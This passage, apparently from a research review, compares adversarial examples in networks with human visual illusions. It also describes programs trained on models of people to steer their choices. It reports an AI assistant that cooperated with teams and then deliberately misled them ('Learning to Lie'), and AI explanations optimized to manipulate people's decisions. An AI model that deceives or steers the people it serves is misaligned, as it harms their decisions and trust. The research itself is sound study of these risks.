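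Ordinary mistakes may also differ in kind from the errors that attacks find. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. The network's ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on easy images. Restricting attacks to changes that produced valid images for the task cut adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the rest were near the true boundary.

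If human errors are mostly excusable, a search for human adversarial examples will tend to find pictures that really are ambiguous. It would then be hard to tell whether a change fooled people or altered what the picture shows. The strongest results so far have this problem.

### Candidate reasons for human resistance

How much more people resist these changes than networks do depends on the network. People are far less sensitive than standard networks, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found only about a twofold gap between people and a robustly trained network. People therefore seem resistant partly because standard networks are poor surrogates for them.

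Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that might explain the rest of people's greater resistance: feedback within the brain, richer experience, vision that serves many purposes, and knowledge of three-dimensional structure. For each, they cite experiments in which making a network more like a person in that respect also made it more robust. These experiments don't establish whether the same differences protect people.

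Unlike most image classifiers, the visual cortex has many connections within each stage and from later stages back to earlier ones. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which adding either kind of connection made networks more robust.

The evidence that feedback helps people resist is mixed. Most images from the glance experiment were easy to identify on a longer look, but some extra errors remained, and the stronger perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues hardly weakened with longer viewing. If feedback gradually corrected such errors, longer viewing should have reduced them. Feedback may have already corrected what it could within 100 milliseconds, or the altered pictures may really have shown something else, leaving nothing to correct. None of these experiments measured or blocked feedback.

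People may resist more because they learn from richer experience. A network usually learns from still photographs that people have chosen and framed, while a child sees objects move, turn and pass behind one another, and also learns about them through other senses. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which both convolutional and self-attention networks became more robust as their training datasets grew.

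More images may not be enough, though. Kindermans and Staats trained their networks on practically unlimited examples and still found adversarial errors almost everywhere. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these errors. In that task, the range of variation in the examples mattered more than their number. The same could be true for people, who see objects in dim light, in glare and from the corner of the eye.

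People may resist adversarial changes more than networks do partly because they use vision for many tasks. A network trained only to name objects can rely on any pattern that predicts the name. People also use vision to reach for things, judge distances and recognise faces, and a faint texture that happens to predict "cat" may be useless for those tasks. Mao and colleagues reported in 2020 that training a network on several tasks at once made it more robust to attacks on each task.

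**Three-dimensional structure.** People usually see a scene as solid objects at different distances, which most classifiers represent only indirectly at best. A perturbation spread evenly over a dog and the lawn behind it doesn't correspond to a change in either one, so a system that separated the two might be less affected by it. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks become more robust when they separate objects from their background, represent depth, or encode each object separately.

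### Filtering in the eye and the early visual system

The eye may remove some perturbations before the brain can interpret them. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered panda, and they point out that some perturbations are too small to change what a screen displays. In such cases, people would fail to respond because of the limits of the eye or the screen, and we would learn little about how they recognise objects.

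Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight can't be the main difference. Some attacks change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and people see these changes clearly without being misled. The same evolutionary program produced some images that people could interpret and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second group relied on invisible detail. Changes of only 2 levels also had a small effect on people's choices, so limited eyesight does not completely protect people from small changes.

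A more specific proposal concerns gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. Current flows between two neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages:

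I = g · (V₂ − V₁)

V₁ and V₂ are the two cells' voltages, and g is the strength of the connection. A cell that is brighter than its neighbours loses current to them, which smooths out isolated fluctuations. The researchers ran the simulation for 300 milliseconds on each image and passed the result to a standard network. They took the filter's settings from biology and did not adjust them during training.

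Three networks with this filter classified 48%, 68% and 44% of images correctly under an attack with repeated steps. Instead compressing the image file or reducing the number of brightness levels left accuracy at about 10%. When Yue and colleagues also trained the networks with the filter on images with random black and white specks, accuracy under attack rose to 83%, 69% and 85%. They report about 89% accuracy for a network not under attack.

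These results show that this kind of smoothing can protect a network, but Yue and colleagues did not test people. They also report that the benefit disappears if training gradients pass through the filter. This may mean that the filter works partly by denying the attacker a useful gradient, in which case a better attack might get around it. Elsayed and colleagues had computed their gradients through a different imitation of the retina, and their perturbations still fooled networks. A smoothing filter would probably also protect less against the broad, visible changes that Gaziv and colleagues obtained from robustly trained networks.

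According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Han and colleagues used brain scans to show that the early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. Later stages of visual processing might disregard this difference, which would fit the suggestion from the monkey recordings that many patterns of neural activity can correspond to the same perception.

### Images that a network treats as the same

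Adversarial examples show that networks respond to changes that people ignore. Networks can also ignore changes that people notice, which challenges the idea that a more robust network must be more human. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a system treats as equivalent. *MAME* is a method for exploring metamers with the help of human viewers to work out which properties of an image a system is sensitive to.

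In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing a photograph, then adjusted random noise by gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before it, so the network also gave the adjusted noise the same label as the photograph.

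If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise the object in the new image. The researchers asked people to sort such images into 16 categories. For ten standard networks, people recognised the objects well when the match was at an early stage, but did little better than chance when it was at the last stages. Many of those images looked like noise. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

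Relying more on shape is not enough to make a network see as people do. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. People found the metamers of these networks just as hard to recognise as those of ordinary ones. Shape may still help to explain why people preferred the self-attention pictures in Experiment 5.

Robust training helped more, making the late-stage metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. This fits with the finding that perturbations from robustly trained networks strongly affect people. People still recognised these metamers less well than natural images. Among 25 robustly trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099).

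Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The other blurred its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, a standard engineering precaution. People recognised the second network's metamers much more easily. The first network was therefore less human-like than the second, despite its brain-inspired design, so a brain-inspired defence that works on a network may not be the one that people use.

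When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network.

### Images on which networks disagree

Another way to compare networks with people is to find images on which two networks give different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from noise and adjusted it until, for example, network A saw a 7 and not a 3 while network B saw a 3 and not a 7. They scored each image by the weakest of the four conditions:

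c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A assigns to a 7 being present. If A assigns 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B assigns 0.9 to a 3 and 0.2 to a 7, the score is 0.8. The researchers aimed for a score of at least 0.75.

The method avoids the dispute about correct labels because the two networks disagree about the image, so any answer people give counts against at least one of them. Golan and colleagues used it to compare nine models of digit recognition. Thirty people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image. They could give a high rating to several digits or to none.

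When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless, and people's ratings agreed with neither model. When one model had been robustly trained with an L2 budget, the images showed traces of a recognisable digit, and people tended to see the digit that matched that model's classification.

The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative. It learned what images of each digit look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only how to tell the classes apart. It classified a new image by finding which digit could best have produced it. An image that resembles no digit scores poorly for all of them, so the model is less likely to classify noise as a "7" with high confidence.

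People may resist some attacks for a similar reason. Someone who knows what cats look like can notice that a picture has a faint cat-like texture but lacks everything else a cat should have. The evidence for this comes mainly from simple images. On small colour photographs of objects, the model that best explained people's answers combined a generative approach with ordinary classification. No model fully explained people's answers for either kind of image.

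## How illusions resemble adversarial examples and how they differ

A visual illusion is a picture or scene that looks different from what it measurably is. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines have the same length, but the one with fins spreading outward from its ends looks longer than the one with fins folding back over it. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a checkerboard are the same grey, but the one in a cylinder's shadow looks much lighter. A photograph of a dress that spread online in 2015 looked white and gold to some people and blue and black, the dress's real colours, to others.

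Illusions show that people make systematic visual errors. Many also fit the definition of an adversarial example, because someone designed them to cause the error. But they differ from the altered photographs in several ways.

| | Müller-Lyer figure | Checker shadow | The dress | Photographs altered using networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Drawn by hand | Designed by hand | A chance snapshot | Computed by optimization |
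| Does one recipe work on many inputs? | Yes, on most pairs of lines | Yes, on most pairs of grey patches | No obvious recipe | The program works on most photographs, but each needs its own perturbation |
| What can check the answer? | A ruler | A light meter | A light meter for the photograph, the garment for the fabric | No instrument measures "dog" or "cat" |
| Does it survive knowing the truth? | Yes | Yes | For many people | Largely untested |

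### Finding, reusing and checking an illusion

Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that illusions generally do not resemble small changes to natural images, and that nobody was then generating them by optimizing a network's loss. They called their own pictures a new class of illusions, shared by networks and people. The difference in origin may be minor, though. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) describes a program that draws 25 classical illusions from a few settings, such as the length and angle of the Müller-Lyer fins. Watanabe used it to make varied test images, but searching the same settings for the strongest effect on viewers would be an ordinary adversarial attack.

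Illusions are easier to reuse than perturbations. The Müller-Lyer fins mislead people about lines of many lengths and colours, whereas a perturbation fitted to one photograph rarely fools a network once someone turns the photograph upside down. But the fins can only change how long a line looks, while an attack program can target any of the network's output classes.

The most important difference is that, in an illusion about the length of a line, a ruler can show whether the viewer is wrong, because the line's length doesn't depend on how people describe it. No comparable measurement could settle the dispute over Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs.

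Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) measured errors of this kind in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*. One of their tests used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones. The two central circles differed in size by 2% to 18%, but the surrounding circles made the smaller one look larger. People can detect a 2% difference without the surrounding circles. With them, 107 students picked the larger central circle only 29% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

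The other 71% of choices were errors in the direction that the surroundings favoured. This effect is much larger than the few points in Veerabadran and colleagues' comparisons, and it is easier to interpret because the question had a correct answer. However, the researchers told participants to go by first impressions and not to try to see through the illusions, so some may have reported how the circles looked even when they suspected that the appearance was wrong.

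Measuring an image does not always show whether a viewer is wrong, because the viewer could be judging either the image or the object it depicts. The pixels in the photograph of the dress are roughly pale blue and brown, so someone who gives that answer is right about the photograph but wrong about the garment. Likewise, the two squares in the checker shadow illusion send equal light to the eye, but on a real board the one in shadow would have to be a lighter shade.

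Knowing the truth usually doesn't remove an illusion. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines still see one as longer, which is why psychologists treat the effect as perceptual rather than a matter of judgment. There is less evidence that the effects of altered photographs persist in this way, because viewers in the glance experiment could identify most of the images when they looked longer, and viewers in the unhurried comparisons had no mistaken belief to correct.

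### Illusions as sensible inference

One influential account holds that illusions are a side effect of a good method for interpreting uncertain evidence. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what fraction the surface reflects. If 100 units fall on a square that reflects 30% of them, the square sends back 30 units. If a shadow cuts the light to 50 units, a square that reflects 60% also sends back 30. The eye receives the same amount from both, so the visual system has to estimate the lighting before it can estimate the shade of the surface.

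In the checker-shadow picture, that estimate leads viewers to see the shaded square as lighter, which would be correct for a real checkerboard. The usual explanation of the dress is similar. People who take it to be in bluish shadow discount the blue and see white and gold, while people who take it to be in warm light see blue and black. The photograph gives too little information about the lighting to settle which assumption is right.

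Distance may play the same role in illusions of size. The visual system rescales objects so that a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink. Wincza and colleagues explain that this rescaling can go wrong in a flat picture, where everything is really at about the same distance. They also cite research that found no single mechanism behind all illusions, so the inference account may explain some illusions much better than others.

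Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining evidence with expectations, makes the idea precise. *Fusion of visual and auditory stimuli during saccades*, a 2007 paper, describes how combining the senses in the statistically best way gives the most probable perception, even when it leads to illusions. The ventriloquist effect, in which a voice seems to come from a puppet's moving mouth, is a good example because the arithmetic is simple.

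Suppose that a person's visual estimates of position are typically off by 1° and their auditory estimates by 4°. These figures are illustrative. The best way to combine two independent estimates of one position is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its error:

weight of vision = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/4²) = 1 / 1.0625 = 0.94

Vision gets 94% of the weight and hearing 6%. If the sound comes from 10° away from the puppet, the combined estimate of its location is about 0.6° from the puppet, a shift of about 9.4°.

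That is a large error in a theatre, but the same weighting helps when the sound and the movement come from the same source. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 1/√1.0625, or 0.97°, compared with 4° for hearing alone.

The account also predicts when the illusion should weaken. If poor visibility raised the visual error to 4°, each sense would get half the weight and the sound would shift by 5°. At 16°, vision would get only 6% of the weight. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The ventriloquist effect results from near-optimal bimodal integration*, found this pattern. A visual stimulus that people could locate well captured the sound, but when it was severely blurred, the sound captured the visual stimulus. With less severe blur, people perceived a position in between. Similarly, *Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies* reports that sounds that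 were harder to locate shifted further toward the visual stimulus.

The simple formula assumes that the sound and the sight have the same source, which becomes less plausible as they move apart. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* found that a visual signal biased the perceived location of a sound more strongly when the two were 13.3° apart than when they were 20° apart. If a sound is 10° from the sight, a real listener might therefore hear it shifted by less than 9.4°.

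This account resembles Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, because in both a usually informative cue leads to a wrong answer. But a listener who gives vision 94% of the weight is relying on the more dependable sense, so the illusion can result from a well-chosen weight in an unusual situation. A network may rely just as heavily on fragile patterns, in which case its error may result from a weight that was too high from the start.

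### How much ordinary speech can become an illusion

Famous illusions are hand-picked, so they don't show how often ordinary scenes or sounds could mislead people. Neural networks have adversarial examples near almost every image. In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) asked what share of everyday words and sentences someone could similarly turn into illusions for human listeners.

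The researchers used the McGurk effect, in which lip movements change what a listener hears. For example, the sound "baa" played over a video of someone mouthing "vaa" can sound like "vaa" or "gaa". They changed only the video. They first tried many combinations of speech sounds and lip movements on ten people. Vowels were hard to confuse, but the researchers found ten consonants that the right lip movement could disguise.

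They then drew 200 words at random from the most common words in a large collection of novels, with frequent words more likely to be chosen. The researchers made a misleading video for each of the 147 words that contained a vulnerable consonant. Twenty new participants watched the videos for half of these words, only listened to the other half, and wrote down what they heard.

| Test | Error rate without the misleading video | Error rate with it | Share of sampled speech affected |
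|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10.0% (sound only) | 24.8% | 17% of words, with errors up by more than 30 points |
| Sentences | 13.4% (original video) | 32.8% | 11.5% of sentences, with errors up by more than 10 points |

The 17% figure is rough. Only about ten people watched each word and ten listened to it, so chance alone could easily change the difference for one word by 15 points or more.

The sentences came from *Little Women*. More than 100 people watched each version of a sentence, and they could play it only once. One viewer heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". The paper gives conflicting counts for this test. The 11.5% corresponds to 23 of 200 sentences, but elsewhere the researchers say they sampled 300, which would make the share 7.7%. Either figure is probably a lower bound on what the method could do, because the researchers made videos for only about 30 sentences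 that looked promising.

Some of the extra errors may have come from distraction. A video that doesn't match the sound could make any listener less accurate, and the original videos helped people by letting them read the speaker's lips. The experiments had no control with mismatched but harmless lip movements. A few of the reported mistakes do match the lip movements. The method pairs the first sound of "there's" with the lip movement for "b", and some people heard "There's gratitude for you!" as "Bears gratitude for you". But viewers of the same video often wrote down different things, so this was closer to an untargeted attack than to one designed to produce a particular wrong answer.

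Guan and Valiant could also predict which words were vulnerable from their consonants and where these occurred. Their predictions correlated at 0.57 with the results for words not used to fit the model. Errors rose by an average of 50 points for words where the model predicted a rise of more than 30. An attacker could use such a model as a surrogate to choose words that are likely to fail, without testing each one on people.

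This is the nearest auditory parallel to the density of adversarial examples, because the researchers sampled ordinary speech before trying to disrupt it and because the recording can be used to check what the speaker said. But Guan and Valiant say it is not strictly the human counterpart. An adversarial image is very close to an ordinary photograph, whereas a clip in which the lips say one thing and the voice another is unlike anything people normally encounter. The mistake is also reasonable, because people normally use both sight and sound to understand speech.

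Guan and Valiant also looked for sounds that divide listeners, as the dress divides viewers. In 2018, about half of the people who played a popular recording heard "Laurel", and the other half heard "Yanny" or something similar. The researchers searched 5,000 computer-spoken words for those with a similar mix of high and low frequencies, then filtered and slowed the sound. They played the five most promising clips to 15 people. When the word was "worlds", five people heard it correctly, four heard something like "yikes", and six heard "nights" or "lights". All five clips split the listeners, although the researchers doubt that the method would work for most words.

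### Whether machines see the same illusions

Some networks respond to illusions much as people do. Watanabe cites work in which networks trained for prediction reproduced illusory motion. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) lists a study in which networks trained on ImageNet had an illusion-like response to the scintillating grid, where people see dark spots flicker at the crossings. Responses from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are harder to interpret because the training data include famous illusions and explanations of them, so a model can give a human-like answer from memory.

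Ullman tested for this by pairing ten illusions with look-alikes that contained no illusion. In one, the two Müller-Lyer lines really had very different lengths. The three leading models he tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised real illusions but also reported illusions in most of the look-alikes and even in some simple control images. When the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion, they reported illusions in nearly all of the look-alikes. Ullman did not test people but assumed they would answer correctly, which is a reasonable assumption when one line is several times longer than the other.

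Newer models still had this problem in early 2026. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the relevant property in 27 classic illusions so that "the same" was no longer the right answer. They made the same change to control images without the misleading surroundings. They counted a model as correct only if it gave the right answers to both a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

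| Model | Classic illusion | Illusion after the change | Control | Control after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on the illusions and 44 on the controls. From the ratio of these drops, 1.97, Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was recalling the standard answer instead of looking. They interpret Claude Opus 4.1's ratio of about 1 as a competition between memory and vision. The small Qwen model also did badly on the changed controls, so it may have had trouble seeing the difference.

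On size illusions, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on the changed figures by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the model could already detect the difference. But the instruction may have mostly switched its usual answer from "same" to "different", which would also raise one score and lower the other.

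Watanabe tested two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked which line was actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and whether it could reason before answering. When asked which line looked longer, they gave the illusory answer much more often, including in 71% to 89% of cases where the question stated that the lines were equal.

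The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" prompts both people and models to name a line, so Watanabe also reversed the fins and other misleading elements to check whether the answers followed them. When Sonnet could reason first and named a side, it chose the illusory side 85% of the time, even though the question had stated the truth. It did so every time for the Müller-Lyer and checker-shadow figures. Haiku without reasoning chose the illusory side 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

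These answers resemble the human pattern, in which an illusion persists even when the viewer knows the truth, but a model could also produce them by detecting which way the fins point and repeating what people say about such figures. Reversing the fins would not rule this out, and Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The near-perfect answers about physical length have a similar weakness, because the lines in the misleading drawings were always equal and a model could answer "the same" from memory. The models did detect real differences of 10%, but these differences appeared only in drawings without the misleading elements.

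Both models also reported illusions that were absent. They described control versions of two well-known motion illusions as moving or shimmering in at least 94% of cases, and reported a triangle in at least 90% of drawings from which Watanabe had removed the cues that make people see one. The tests used only one developer's models and had no human participants. The results show that a match between a model's answers and human reports is weak evidence of shared perception unless the model also stops reporting the illusion when its cause is removed.

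### Whether training makes people less susceptible

Explaining an illusion doesn't remove it, but practice with feedback can weaken it. Jeong, Han and Choi (2024), in *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, used the tilt illusion, in which slanted stripes around a small striped patch make the patch look tilted. Twenty people turned the patch until it looked vertical or horizontal. After five days of training with feedback, the illusion had weakened in the group that practised with the surrounding stripes and, to a lesser extent, in a group that practised on the patch alone.

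In a second experiment, 14 people trained with surrounding stripes at only one angle. The illusion weakened for that angle but not reliably for its mirror image, although the evidence for a difference was borderline (p = 0.048). Jeong and colleagues argue that such a narrow effect reflects a change in perception. But participants might instead have learned to correct their answers by a few degrees, which could also produce a narrow effect because the same correction would be in the wrong direction for the mirror image. *Improved fidelity of orientation perception* reports a reduction in the tilt illusion that lasted more than four months.

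Years of professional practice may have a broader effect. Wincza and colleagues compared the students with 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers, whose work requires judging the size of features in medical images. The experts were more accurate on the Ebbinghaus illusion and on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two bars look longer. They did better on the Müller-Lyer figure only when the lines differed by 28% or more. They had no advantage with Shepard's tabletops, two identical shapes that look different because they point in different directions.

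The study compared existing groups, so it can't show that training caused the difference. The experts were about 14 years older on average, and neither their years of experience nor the number of images they viewed per day predicted their accuracy. The researchers found no difference between radiography and psychology students, which they take as evidence against a difference in ability before training, but that comparison had only 12 people in each group. The experts were also not immune to the Ebbinghaus illusion. They chose the larger circle 49% of the time, about as often as someone guessing, compared with 29% for the students.

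## Programs that learn to steer human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) looked for weaknesses in people's choices rather than their perception. They trained a network to imitate people on a simple task, trained a second program to steer the network's choices, and then used that program to steer new people. In a game with two options, these people picked the program's favoured option 70% of the time.

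This effect is much larger than the shifts of a few points in Veerabadran and colleagues' picture comparisons, but the choices are harder to call mistakes, because the program decided when each option paid and people are supposed to respond to payment.

### How the researchers built the adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions. They used these records to train a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it after every trial. From a person's last choice, the reward it brought and whatever is on the screen, the network predicts the person's next choice. Training minimises this loss:

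L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here Θ stands for the network's parameters, aₜⁿ is what person n did on trial t, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network had given to that action. A choice the network rated 80% likely adds 0.22 to the loss, and one it rated 10% likely adds 2.30.

The trained network is the surrogate model. Unlike most of the surrogates in the image experiments, it learned from people's own choices.

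The researchers then stopped updating the surrogate and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that score highly. On each trial the adversary set what the surrogate saw or earned, and it scored when the surrogate behaved as the researchers wanted. Because an early reward can affect many of the surrogate's later choices, they trained the adversary to maximise its total score over the whole task. This training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on volunteers.

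Finally, new volunteers played against the trained adversary. In two of the three tasks, the surrogate received each of the volunteer's choices, so its internal state summarised that person's history. The adversary used this state to set the next reward. In the other task, the adversary had no information about the person.

### Choosing between two squares

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward (one cent) or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would earn a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it couldn't simply assign more rewards to the target.

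The surrogate was trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate, so most of the effect transferred to people.

The 70% is compared with an even split rather than with a control group. A group given the same 50 rewards in random order would have shown whether people favour one side anyway, although a preference 20 points above an even split would be surprising.

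In simulations, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target, until the surrogate was choosing it regularly. It then assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the surrogate was unlikely to choose that square. In a hypothetical example, the adversary places ten of the other square's rewards during a period when someone picks the target on 90% of trials. On average, the person will find one of them and never learn about the other nine.

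The adversary also rewarded the target less often once the preference had formed, and briefly more often when the surrogate chose the other square. In some simulations, the surrogate tended to try the other square, get nothing, and return to the target on the next trial. The adversary exploited this by placing a reward on the other square just after the surrogate had left it.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that updates an estimate of each option's value after each result. That adversary got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one trained on Q-learning got the human surrogate to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the one trained on the human surrogate got the Q-learner to choose it 55.2% of the time. Much of each adversary's success therefore came from exploiting behaviour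 specific to the learner it was trained on, much as a perturbation made for one network is often less effective on a dissimilar one.

### Withholding a response

The second task had 350 trials. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared on 90% of trials, and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary's goal was to cause as many errors as possible. It could only change the order of the shapes, because the number of each was fixed.

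People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001). The surrogate had learned from 770 people who saw a random order, and 139 new people faced the adversary. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, which could have hidden part of the effect if the adversary caused some people to make that many.

The extra 2.2 errors amount to about six per thousand trials. The adversary caused these errors by spreading the rare shapes through the task but placing more of them late, when people were more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have failed, because people would have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

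### A trust game

In the third task, a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee for ten rounds. Each round, the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. An investor who sends 10 units gets back 15 if the trustee returns half, but only 7.5 if it returns a quarter.

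The researchers had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. These people tended to invest more after a generous repayment. The researchers trained a surrogate on these people's choices and used it to build two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The selfish adversary played 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. The fair adversary played 155 people and also repaid generously in early rounds, but later adjusted its repayments to the size of the investments. For an investment of 10 units it returned about 30%, which left each player with roughly 20.

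Both adversaries met their goals better than the random trustee did (p < 0.001), but the selfish adversary's result doesn't isolate the effect of steering. The random trustee returned half of what it received on average. If people had invested the same amounts regardless of what they got back, a trustee that always returned a quarter would have kept 50% more without influencing anybody. A better control would be a trustee that followed a simple, stingy rule.

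### How far to trust the imitation

An adversary can exploit only the weaknesses that its surrogate reproduces, and a surrogate can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but its predictions don't depend on rewards, so an adversary trained on it would learn nothing about steering people with rewards. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes this problem in a task where the better option sometimes changes. A model that mostly repeated its last choice predicted people reasonably well, but the choices it generated did not look human. Centaur, a language model trained on data from many psychology experiments, sometimes appeared to switch options at random.

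Steering also puts the surrogate in situations absent from its training data, where it may predict poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, with no more than ten units, to limit this problem. The small drop from 76.4% to 70% suggests that they largely succeeded in the two-square task.

A later experiment suggests that an adversary does more harm when it has a better surrogate. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for ten rounds, then attacked them over the next fifteen. The attack on 13 teams used a machine-learning model fitted to people's behaviour, and these teams scored below the level projected from their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The attack on 12 other teams used a hand-designed psychological model, and the drop in their scores could have been chance (p = 0.12). Early scores are an imperfect guide to later ones, but the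 effects of the two kinds of attack also differed significantly from each other (p < 0.05).

### A geometric account of the steering

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics by watching simulations, because the surrogate's internal state is hard to interpret. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues replaced such surrogates with recurrent networks of only four units. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar published a similar approach in *Nature* in 2025, and SciTechDaily reports that their model could predict individuals' choices, including poor ones.

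The network has so few units that one can map how its state moves under a given input. If the same thing happens on every trial, such as choosing one square and getting nothing, the state may settle at a fixed point, where more repetition doesn't change it. George and colleagues describe each fixed point by a number L*, apparently the log-odds of a choice, where zero means a 50% chance.

In the two-square task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of one square moved from −0.24 to +1.11 when the adversary was active (p < 0.001). Read as log-odds, these values correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. If that square was the target, the shift would fit the adversary's tactic of making rewards less frequent, because people would keep choosing the square after repeated failures. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change reliably (p = 0.396).

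The task with the rare shape gave a more dramatic result, but one that is harder to interpret. The fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013), or from 6% to 79% if it measures the chance of pressing. Yet people made only about two more errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes what the network would do if the rare shape kept appearing forever, which did not happen in the experiment.

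The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper twice, without specifying the main conference or a workshop. The two abstracts interpret the same numbers differently. According to one, adversaries reshape "the entire attractor landscape" of human decisions, while according to the other, they change specific parts and leave the rest intact. The second interpretation better fits the unchanged rewarded choices. Neither abstract mentions new participants, and both tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, so the paper is probably a reanalysis of existing data.

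George and colleagues propose using the method to audit platforms that control rewards. An auditor would fit a four-unit network to each user's behaviour, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. The auditor couldn't determine the cause from drift alone, since a user's tastes may change or one option may improve. Most platforms also offer far more than two options, and their rewards are harder to identify than a smiling face.

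They also report that people's normal fixed points predict how susceptible they are to steering (r = −0.60, slope −0.86). If susceptibility here means the change from the normal value to the steered one, some of this correlation is automatic. A person who starts high has less room to rise, and the slope would be −1 even if the steered values were unrelated to the normal ones. A convincing test would measure the same people before and during steering, but Dezfouli and colleagues had recorded ordinary and steered choices from different people.

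### Explanations written to mislead

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) came closer to the method of the image attacks by using gradients to search for an input that would change people's answers. In four tasks, people saw an AI model's recommendation while judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An explanation beside each recommendation showed how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had supposedly counted for or against it.

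The researchers collected judgments from 272 people and trained a small network to predict the final decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce a chosen decision:

minimise L(H(x, m, e′), t), where the sum of e′ has the same sign as m

Here H is the network that imitates people, x is the case, m is the recommendation (+1 or −1), e′ is the new explanation, t is the target decision and L is the loss. The condition on the sum requires the explanation to support the recommendation, but the support can be so weak that people reject the recommendation.

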